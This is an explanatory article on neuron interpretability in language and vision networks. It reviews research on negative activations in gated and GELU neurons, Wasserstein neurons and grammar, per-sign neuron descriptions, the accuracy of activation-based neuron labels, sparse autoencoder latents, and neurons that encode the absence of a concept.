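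Many of this neuron's largest negative activations fall on the word "at" where the next word should be "once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the training data contained machine-made paraphrases that replaced "once" with "when". If so, the neuron would have learned to promote "when" after "at" because that error appeared in the data.

The trend towards weakening in later layers may not hold for models without gates. Gerstner and Schütze point out that earlier researchers found weakening neurons mostly in the early layers of GPT-2, which uses GELU. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), Oh, Ahn and Yu trained GELU models of three sizes to study how read and write weights pair up. For each neuron, they averaged the direction in the state that raises its activation over many inputs, then measured the angle between that average direction and the neuron's write weights.

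In Oh and colleagues' largest model, with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons had an angle above 90 degrees, so they wrote at least partly against what they read. Before training, the share was half, as expected by chance. The 83.2% figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results, because Oh and colleagues counted every angle above 90 degrees, while Gerstner and Schütze required a cosine below −0.5, which is an angle above 120 degrees. But the share rose to 98.5% among the 16 most strongly paired neurons in each layer.

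Oh and colleagues also found that the sign of this pairing forms within the first few percent of training, but doesn't form when the word order of the training text is shuffled, so the model learns it from language. When they reversed only the sign of the opposed neurons' write weights, keeping the read weights and the lengths of the write vectors the same, the model's output shifted towards common tokens.

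### A description for each sign

If a neuron's positive and negative activations occur in different contexts, each sign needs its own description. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore took every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 gated neurons, and collected the texts with its most positive and most negative activations separately. A language model then described each set. Transluce released the resulting database of 917,504 descriptions, which cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

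One of the neurons they highlight distinguishes the two coasts of the United States. Its most negative activations come from texts about Portland, Puget Sound and the town of Kent in Washington State. Its most positive ones come from texts about east coast beers, but also from texts about ski routes in the eastern Sierra, which is in California. Xu and colleagues' method maps every negative activation to 0, so it would label this neuron only "east" and treat texts about Puget Sound like any text on which the neuron is inactive.

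The descriptions predict activations fairly well. On 100 random neurons, with one side of each chosen at random, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by a human expert. As with the earlier GPT-4 descriptions, this score doesn't measure what a neuron writes.

Splitting by sign also doesn't separate the four combinations. A positive activation from two positive sums and one from two negative sums go into the same list, and the larger values dominate it. Neuron 31.9634 would still get a description based on doors and volcanoes. Similarly, Choi and colleagues report that neurons that matter to a particular output sometimes have activations outside the top range, where the descriptions in their database may not apply.

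### The "Texas" circuit

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce and Stanford later used these descriptions to trace how the same Llama model answers a question in two steps. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for most of this behaviour.

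They estimated every neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits with RelP, an attribution method that multiplies the activation by an estimate of the output's sensitivity to it. They kept the 257 neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Each neuron's name ends in a plus or a minus, which fits the database's separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Thirteen of the 23 have a minus.

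| Group | Neurons | With a minus |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 4 |
| State | 6 | 4 |
| Dallas | 2 | 1 |
| Texas | 2 | 1 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 3 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 0 |

The neurons with a minus needed positive contributions to pass the selection threshold. Contribution is activation times sensitivity, so if the activation is negative, the sensitivity must be negative too. These neurons support the model's answer because their activations are below zero, but they would be near the bottom of a list ordered from highest activation to lowest. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand, so the share of 13 in 23 isn't an estimate for the whole model.

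An attribution is only an estimate, so the researchers also intervened on each group, multiplying its activations by a fixed factor between −4 and 4 and checking the model's top prediction. The prediction changed for every group except "State", in the way the group's name suggests. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

The clearest result comes from L23/N8079-, a neuron in the "Say a capital" group. The description of its negative side is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most examples, scaling this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as "Austin" to "Texas". Since the neuron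 contributes to naming a capital, the change presumably comes from scaling it down.

Strengthening such a neuron means making its activation more negative. Doubling an activation of −2 to −4 increases the push towards naming a capital. Adding 2 instead raises the activation to 0 and removes the push.

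## What is lost when negative values are removed?

The neurons that promote "again" and "Austin" show that a value below zero can support a prediction, but the researchers picked them partly for being easy to interpret, so they don't show how much a model depends on such values. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They set only the negative pre-activations to zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer of several language models, then measured what the models could no longer do. In two of the three main models, the damage was mostly to grammar.

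### Choosing neurons by shape instead of size

The team chose its neurons with a measure from Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, a study of how to compress language models. The measure starts from a neuron's pre-activations on every token of a long text. After subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, it compares their distribution with the standard bell curve, also called a Gaussian. The two nearly coincide for most neurons. For a few they differ a lot, and the Wasserstein distance measures by how much:

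W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q)| dq

Here F⁻¹(q) is the value below which a fraction q of the neuron's pre-activations fall, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the same for the bell curve. In effect, the formula matches the two sets of values by rank and averages the gaps. A neuron whose pre-activation was −1 on half of all tokens and +1 on the other half would score about 0.54. In Llama-2-7B, a random neuron scored 0.050, and one of the unusual neurons, which the researchers call Wasserstein neurons, scored 0.524.

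Because of the rescaling, the Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on the overall size of a neuron's values. Neurons with a high distance still mattered more than those with large values. Sawmya and colleagues deleted most of the read weights of 3% of neurons in Llama-3-8B. (They counted every weighted sum in an MLP block as a neuron, including those that write back to the state.) Perplexity rose more when they pruned the 3% with the highest Wasserstein distance than when they pruned the 3% with the highest average output, the highest variance or the largest weights. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Wasserstein neurons have slightly smaller weights, so the pruning method removed more of their weights.

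Neurons with a high score usually also have high mapping difficulty, meaning that they give dissimilar outputs for similar inputs. Mapping difficulty is the average distance between a neuron's outputs for two inputs divided by the distance between the inputs, with both distances rescaled. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons by each measure. The neurons on both lists made up 67% to 83% of all the neurons on either. The overlap was much smaller with lists ranked by lopsidedness (24% to 53%) or by heavy tails (8% to 28%). Choosing neurons by mapping difficulty instead gave similar results in the main experiment.

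In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the irregular part of these distributions lies mostly below zero. In OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, it lies above zero. Training seems to have put this structure in a range that the model's activation function doesn't set to zero.

### What the clamp removes

The intervention replaces a pre-activation a with max(a, 0). In Pythia, this removes only the small negative activations that GELU produces.

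Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B have gated neurons, whose activation is the SiLU of a gate value multiplied by a plain weighted sum of the inputs. In these models, the clamp sets negative gate values to zero. SiLU of zero is zero, so the clamp silences the whole neuron on every token where the gate was negative. The activation it removes can be positive or negative, because the plain sum can have either sign.

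Clamping the gate to remove its negative values would erase exactly the cases in which the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied supports "again". The neuron's large negative activations would survive because they come from a positive gate. The experiment therefore tests whether models use negative pre-activations, not what strongly negative activations do in a gated model.

### Grammar against everything else

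The researchers measured grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering a wide range of constructions. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only three constructions: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context.

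Any badly damaged model might do worse on grammar, so a comparison with the intact model isn't enough. One control clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other clamped enough of the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance to raise perplexity as much as clamping the 1% had, which took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35% to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Clamping Wasserstein neurons had a far larger effect, with 2% per layer doubling perplexity in Llama and Mistral and 5% doubling it in Qwen.

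The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the average across eight tests of knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning, such as ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation).

| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1%, Wasserstein | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40%, matched control | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
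| Mistral 7B | 1%, Wasserstein | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50%, matched control | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1%, Wasserstein | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20%, matched control | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Llama's TSE score fell from 84.4% to 55.2%, not far above guessing, and Mistral's fell to 54.6%. The matched control harmed both models' text prediction just as much, yet their TSE scores rose slightly. On the eight other tests, the matched control did much more harm. Clamping a random 1% changed every score by less than one point.

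Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of a system impairs task X more than task Y, and damage to another part impairs Y more than X. If we knew only that the Wasserstein clamp hurt TSE most, the reason could be that TSE is sensitive to any damage. The matched control rules this out because it damaged the models just as much, as measured by perplexity, but hurt the other tests instead.

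The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* describes the double dissociation as a general result. It holds in Llama and Mistral but not in Qwen, where the Wasserstein clamp also did slightly more harm than the control on the eight other tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ and point out that the average over all three shows the pattern, but it is fairer to say that two of the three models show it. Even in Llama, BLiMP scores fell no further than scores on the eight other tests, so the evidence that the clamp especially harms grammar in that model depends heavily on TSE.

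Neither control matches neurons on how far the clamp moves their activations. If Wasserstein neurons have larger or more frequent negative activations than other neurons, the clamp removes more from each of them, which could account for part of their apparent importance. It would not explain why grammar suffers in particular.

More detailed measurements in Llama also suggest that the Wasserstein clamp harms grammar. Compared with the matched control, it added prediction error mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, rather than on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Early layers mattered most. Clamping 1% of neurons in only the first four of Llama's 32 layers raised the error on words like "ever" by 20%, and clamping later layers as well increased the damage.

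As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal. The work on Wasserstein neurons so far comes from overlapping sets of authors. *Input differentiation via negative computation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit that is part of this work, had already reported that constraining negative values harms a model.

### Similar inputs at different depths below zero

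To see how such a neuron could help with grammar, Kong and colleagues examined neuron 5176 in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B. They sampled 2,000 tokens from Wikipedia text, formed 1,000 pairs, and looked for those with similar inputs but pre-activations that were far apart. The ten most separated pairs were mostly grammatical words, including one pair of "for" and "the".

In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron separated the two words by making one much more negative than the other, rather than giving them opposite signs. The researchers call this negative differentiation. For inputs below the point where GELU reaches its minimum, the order reverses, so the word with the more negative pre-activation gets an activation closer to zero. Neither word would appear in a gallery of top-activating examples. The clamp sets both activations to zero, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the two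 words.

Two negative activations can differ by at most 0.17. The study of neuron 5176 also covers what the neuron separates, but not what it writes. Other neurons in the same layer have similarly clear patterns. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from other tokens, neuron 5776 numbers, and neuron 4093 past-tense verbs.

Negative differentiation is common in Pythia 1.4B. In every layer except the first, among the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty, at least 30% of the most separated pairs had two negative values. It is much rarer in Llama, where most separated pairs have one negative and one positive value. This weakens the link between the two halves of the study, because the mechanism is clearest in Pythia, while the double dissociation comes from Llama and Mistral.

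In Pythia, clamping negative values to zero in 5% of the Wasserstein neurons harmed grammar more at later points in training, as the neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve. The controls showed little or no such trend. In Llama, layers with more both-negative pairs suffered more from the clamp. Kong and colleagues treat the Llama result as only suggestive, because the clamp sets both members of such a pair to zero but leaves a pair with opposite signs partly separated. This could produce some of the correlation by itself.

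Pre-activations often fall in the range where GELU reverses their order. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that 60% to 62% of pre-activations were below the function's minimum at −0.75 in a conventional GELU transformer trained three times from different random starts. But a pre-activation far below that point produces an activation very close to zero, so many of these values may have little effect individually.

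Negative pre-activations can misleadingly suggest that a neuron has a second meaning, as one neuron from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) shows. Its highest pre-activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", while its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are". But GELU shrinks −6.4 to less than a billionth in magnitude. The neuron's average pre-activation is −2.0, which GELU turns into about −0.05, so "is" differs from a more typical token only in lacking that small negative output. A clear pattern in the pre-activations is not evidence that the network uses it, which is why it was worth trying to clamp the negative values.

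### Is it the sign or the size?

Kong and colleagues also compared the clamp with three other changes to the activation function. They applied each change to the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance and to equal numbers of random neurons. Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive values only, which removes the curve but keeps the values roughly the same, made very little difference. Even in the neurons chosen for their irregular shape, setting the positive pre-activations to zero did more damage than setting the negative ones to zero, so the positive side carries more of what the model uses.

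The last change reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs, so that −0.2 became +0.2. With 2% of neurons changed in this way, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. That was worse even than removing the positive values. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign carries essential information, because the intervention keeps each value's magnitude. They add that it largely preserves the neurons' contribution to normalization, so a change in the overall scale of the state is unlikely to explain the damage. (That argument is strongest when a neuron's vector is roughly at right angles to the rest of the state. Otherwise, reversing the vector changes the state's length.)

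This control doesn't fully separate sign from size. Turning −0.2 into +0.2 moves the value by 0.4, while turning it into 0 moves it by 0.2, so by the effect formula the reversal should have about twice the effect. The observed gap is much larger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so a doubling adds about 0.7 to that error, while a rise from 6.50 to 2,277 adds about 5.9, more than eight times as much. Errors can compound from layer to layer, so the larger move may still explain some of the excess. The result is good evidence that these neurons' small negative outputs push the model in a direction that matters, but weaker evidence that sign matters independently of how far the value moves.

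### Used, but perhaps not needed

Kong and colleagues argue that the negative region of GELU and SiLU does more than make training easier, and the clamp result supports this, at least for models already trained with that region. The result does not establish whether a model needs the region to learn grammar. ReLU models have no negative region, and Kong and colleagues accept that these models must learn grammar by some other mechanism.

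Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, found a similar difference on the positive side between what a trained model relies on and what it needs during training. They took two small models, with 9 million and 30 million parameters, and removed the part of SiLU that keeps rising as its input grows. This increased the average prediction error by 0.40 from 5.73 in the smaller model, and by 0.96 from 3.55 in the larger. They then trained models from the start with a gate that peaks at 0.88 and falls back towards zero. The error of these models was 0.11% lower than that of ordinary models at the smaller size and 0.12% higher at the larger.

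The two kinds of model used their gates differently but reached nearly the same error. In the ordinary 30-million-parameter model, gate values above 0.88 occurred only 5% of the time but accounted for 51% of the gate's squared output. In the alternative model, they occurred 4% of the time and accounted for 8% of the squared output. Ge and colleagues infer that a network adapts to whichever gate it trains with, though they tested this only on models hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. If networks adapt in the same way to how a gate handles negative values, the collapse in Llama's grammar reflects how that model learned to produce grammatical text, and another model could do so without negative values.

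## Does a high activation show that a concept is present?

Most neuron labels describe what the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have in common, because researchers chose them by looking at high positive activations. The magnitude assumption should therefore hold best for these activations, but the labels don't show how often a neuron is also active on inputs that lack the concept.

### Precision and recall

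Suppose we run 10,000 photographs, 100 of them snowy, through the network with the invented snow neuron and count how many raise the neuron's activation above each of three thresholds.

| Activation | Photographs with snow | Photographs without snow | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 95 | 396 | 95% | 19% |
| Above 5 | 70 | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Above 8 | 40 | 4 | 40% | 91% |

Recall is the share of snowy photographs on which the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold. Precision is the share of photographs above the threshold that show snow. At a threshold of 2, the neuron has very high recall but low precision, because photographs without snow are 99 times as common as snowy ones, and the neuron exceeds 2 on 4% of them.

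If r is the recall, f the share of snowless photographs above the threshold and b the base rate (the share of all photographs that show snow), then:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

With r = 0.95, f = 0.04 and b = 0.01, the precision is 19%. In a ski resort's archive, where half the photographs show snow, the same neuron with the same threshold would have a precision of 96%. So any figure for a neuron's precision has to come with a description of the inputs it was tested on.

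Four in five of the photographs that raise the neuron's activation above 2 do not show snow. The label "snow" would still look right to someone who saw only the 20 photographs with the highest activations, because nearly all of those would show snow.

A neuron can also have high precision and low recall. Freiesleben notes that in one image network, Network Dissection matched as many as 37 units with "airplane". If each unit is active on only some airplanes, a low activation in any one of them is weak evidence that the photograph contains no airplane.

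### Neurons with several meanings

Precision is often low because a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it is active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes such a neuron in a small language model with a single MLP block of 512 neurons. It is active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Its activity narrows down what the input could be, but not to one concept.

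A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works if concepts that share a neuron rarely occur together, because the other neurons in the combination then show which concept is present. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages suit this scheme well, since a text is rarely in two languages at once.

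Their calculation with a single neuron shows that a polysemantic neuron can lower prediction error even without superposition. The neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

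A model can represent a concept that isn't evident from any single neuron's top-activating examples. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 top-activating examples of every neuron in their model for Arabic script. They found only one Arabic text, and that neuron's other examples were 18 English texts and one in Cyrillic. The model still distinguished Arabic script, through a pattern spread across dozens of neurons.

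### The interpretability illusion

The contents of a gallery also depend on which texts a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer language model. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that summarize it in BERT's last layer. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the model's running state, not units inside an MLP block.

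The sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 suggested a clear label in each of three datasets, but the three labels were unrelated. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events that began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

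To check that this wasn't a quirk of one coordinate, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed sets of ten sentences to two annotators per set, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top-activating sentences for coordinates and in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But both also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets of top-activating sentences for randomly chosen directions in the state. Across the four collections, a single coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

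They offer a geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out differ from one collection to another. A few unusual sentences add to the effect. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that were furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric made the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The illusion persisted when the team excluded these outliers.

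The result for random directions may not fully apply to neurons in MLP blocks, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own pre-activation. This gives a single neuron a special status that a coordinate of the state lacks. The dependence on the dataset is harder to dismiss, because any gallery can only contain texts from the collection that someone searched.

A related problem is that when a neuron is picked as the best for a concept, some of its apparent quality will be luck. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how well single MLP neurons separate sentences with a concept from sentences without it. In one representative model, the most selective neurons separated the two groups by about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to select them, but by only about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, the separation was below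 a chance level that Wu and colleagues had set using made-up concepts.

### How accurate were GPT-4's labels?

GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL let researchers measure precision and recall for many neurons at once. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which placed them in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own assessment.

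To estimate recall, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. The neurons were active on 64% of them. To estimate precision, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them, which it did for 50%. (The paper swaps the two terms, so its "precision" is 0.64 and its "recall" 0.50.) One neuron described as detecting days of the week was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". It was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

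These figures count any activation above zero, so they don't measure how precise the descriptions are for high activations alone. But even for neurons that seemed well explained, the inputs that activated a neuron were quite different from the inputs that fit its description.

A description can get a high score from GPT-4 despite such errors because the scoring used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow makes any correlation hard to detect.

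The team then tested whether the neurons cause the behaviour their descriptions suggest. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has when the prompt says 2000. If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

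They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, swapping whole groups of neurons at a time. The groups came from three methods of selection:

- how strongly GPT-4's descriptions linked the neurons to the concept;
- random choice;
- activations that were high on the relevant words and low on the other words in the test prompts.

Neurons selected by description had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where selecting by description did better than chance but much worse than selecting by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect.

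So activations helped to find neurons that matter, and did so better than the descriptions written from them. But the successful method required high activations on the right words and low activations on others, so it tested both precision and recall. Changing the model's answers also took hundreds of neurons. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

### Does more activation mean more of the concept?

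The claim that a higher activation means more of a concept needs separate evidence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found some. They sorted the sentences in each of four text collections into five groups, from the lowest to the highest values of a coordinate, and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the groups, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. This is still far above chance, so some trends are general, but most hold only for one kind of text.

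Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that a concept occupies a band of activation values, which may lie anywhere in the range. They too use "neuron" for a coordinate of the model's state. They collected each coordinate's values on texts with a known label, such as news stories about sport or business, and found that the values for one label roughly follow a bell curve. They define the label's band as:

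mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, coordinate 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology news. In the middle of the range of values associated with that label, the stories are about microprocessors. Near the top of the range they lean towards business, such as subscription prices for Wi-Fi, and near the bottom they lean towards sport and world news. A higher value on this coordinate therefore doesn't mean a more technological story. This evidence is suggestive but limited, since a language model identified the themes from only ten texts at each point.

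To test causality, the team tried to make models fail on one label without reducing their accuracy on the others. They selected the coordinates with the largest average magnitude on that label (half of all coordinates in GPT-2 and BERT, and 30% in Llama). They then set each one to zero, either on every input or only when its value fell inside the label's band. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

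| Model and task | Target label, always zeroed | Target label, band only | Other labels, always zeroed | Other labels, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia categories | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |
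| BERT, news topics | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

Zeroing only the band removed the target label almost as thoroughly as always zeroing the coordinates, and it usually did less harm to the other labels. It also did less damage to Llama's general text prediction. In the news task, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when only the band was zeroed, and to 12.8 when the coordinates were always zeroed.

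Part of this advantage comes from the method itself, because zeroing only the values in a band changes less than zeroing all of them. The bands also overlap much more than the abstract's phrase "minimal overlap" suggests. When Haider and colleagues compared emotion labels in Llama two at a time, the values overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons and by less than 25% in only 4%. This explains why Llama still lost so much accuracy on the other labels. BERT, which they had trained on the classification tasks, separated the encyclopedia categories far better, with an overlap below 25% in 86% of comparisons. The experiment is decent evidence that information about a concept can lie in the middle of a range, but weak evidence that each concept has its own separate band.

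Numbers provide a cleaner test of whether activation tracks degree, because they have a known order. Wu and colleagues gave 17 language models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, and recorded the activations of MLP neurons. Every model had neurons whose activation closely tracked the number, but the response patterns of these neurons depended on how the researchers selected them.

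When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, the top neurons were all monotonic, with activations that only rise or only fall as the number grows. The selection rule guaranteed this result, so it isn't evidence that activation reflects degree. A neuron that peaks at 20 and falls off evenly on both sides has a linear correlation of almost zero, however precisely it responds to 20. They then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can peak in the middle, predicted their activations on numbers not used to fit the curve. Bell-shaped neurons now appeared in every model, though their share of the top 30 ranged from none in several Qwen models to 43% in Llama-3.1-70B.

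Some of these neurons seem to represent the quantity and not just the digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, a bell-shaped neuron's activations for numerals such as "17" correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 with its activations for the matching number words, such as "seventeen". For random neurons, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5.

If a neuron's response to numbers is bell-shaped, its highest activation shows that the input is close to the number at the peak. A middling activation is ambiguous, because a number below the peak and one above it can produce the same value. If the activation doubles, the input has moved closer to the peak, but it may be larger or smaller than before.

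### How specific are the highest activations?

The best evidence that a high activation shows a concept is present comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is trained separately from the network to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Its units, called latents, are not neurons of the network.

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which a program can identify without human judgment. Only 0.13% of the tokens in their data were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose with activation, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation was evidence of Arabic script, although most weak activations were on other text. For a latent that detects DNA sequences, all ten randomly chosen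 examples with activations above 6 were DNA.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For each of four latents, they used Claude 3 Opus to grade how well about 1,000 activating inputs fitted the latent's label. It graded all the strongly activating inputs as highly consistent with the label. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included some on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

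This is good evidence that a latent's highest activations can identify a concept very precisely, but both teams deliberately chose latents that were easy to check. The result also may not hold for neurons, because SAE training encourages latents to activate rarely and ordinary training doesn't do this for neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the neuron whose activations best matched the Arabic latent was active on a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small fraction of that mixture.

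Even when a latent's highest activations reliably indicate a concept, the latent can be inactive on other texts that contain it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts resembling those that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent was active on them. Of 1,347 clearly labeled latents in Gemma 2 2B, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Bad imitations don't seem to be the cause, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

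Middle and low activations are harder to interpret than high ones, and far more common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that text at the median activation of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is irrelevant to the bridge by Templeton and colleagues' own grading, and argues that the label is misleading. A weak activation might mean that the model is unsure whether the bridge is relevant, that the text is about something related, or that the SAE has split up the model's activations imperfectly. Grading texts against the label can't show which of these explanations is correct.

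One defence is that weak activations affect the output less. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so they argue that labels most need to be accurate at high activations. They concede that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. A commenter on the LessWrong critique adds that removing small activations still harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. Another suggestion in the comments is to ignore a latent unless its activation reaches about half its maximum. That would make the labels more accurate but would hide activations that the model may be using for something else.

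## Can a neuron fire because something is missing?

A gallery of top-activating examples shows what a neuron's strongest inputs contain, but an activation can also be high because of something those inputs lack. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation:

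activation(input with the concept) < activation(input without it)

The definition requires a causal effect. A polar-bear neuron is usually active on photographs without palm trees, but it encodes their absence only if pasting a palm tree beside the bear lowers its activation. The definition is also easy to meet, because a drop of any size counts, and almost any neuron with both positive and negative read weights will have some pattern that lowers its activation. The size of the drop therefore matters, as does whether a person could name the pattern.

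### A negative weight and something to subtract from

To encode the absence of a concept, a neuron needs a source of positive input and a negative read weight on an earlier neuron that detects the concept. Without the positive input, a ReLU neuron would stay at zero whether or not the concept was present.

Suppose a network has to tell Irish setters from Sussex spaniels, which also have reddish-brown coats. One of its neurons has a read weight of +1 on a coat detector and −2 on a detector for spaniel snouts.

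| Coat detector | Snout detector | Pre-activation | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

The top-activating examples all resemble the first row, so anyone looking through them would label the neuron "reddish-brown coat". That label reflects the weight of +1 on the coat but misses the weight of −2 on the spaniel's snout. None of the photographs contains a spaniel's snout, but none contains a bicycle either, so they don't show that the snout's absence matters.

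Inputs with zero activation don't reveal the snout's effect either. The last three rows are all zero after ReLU, so only the pre-activation distinguishes the fourth input, which contained nothing relevant, from the other two, where the snout pushed the value below zero.

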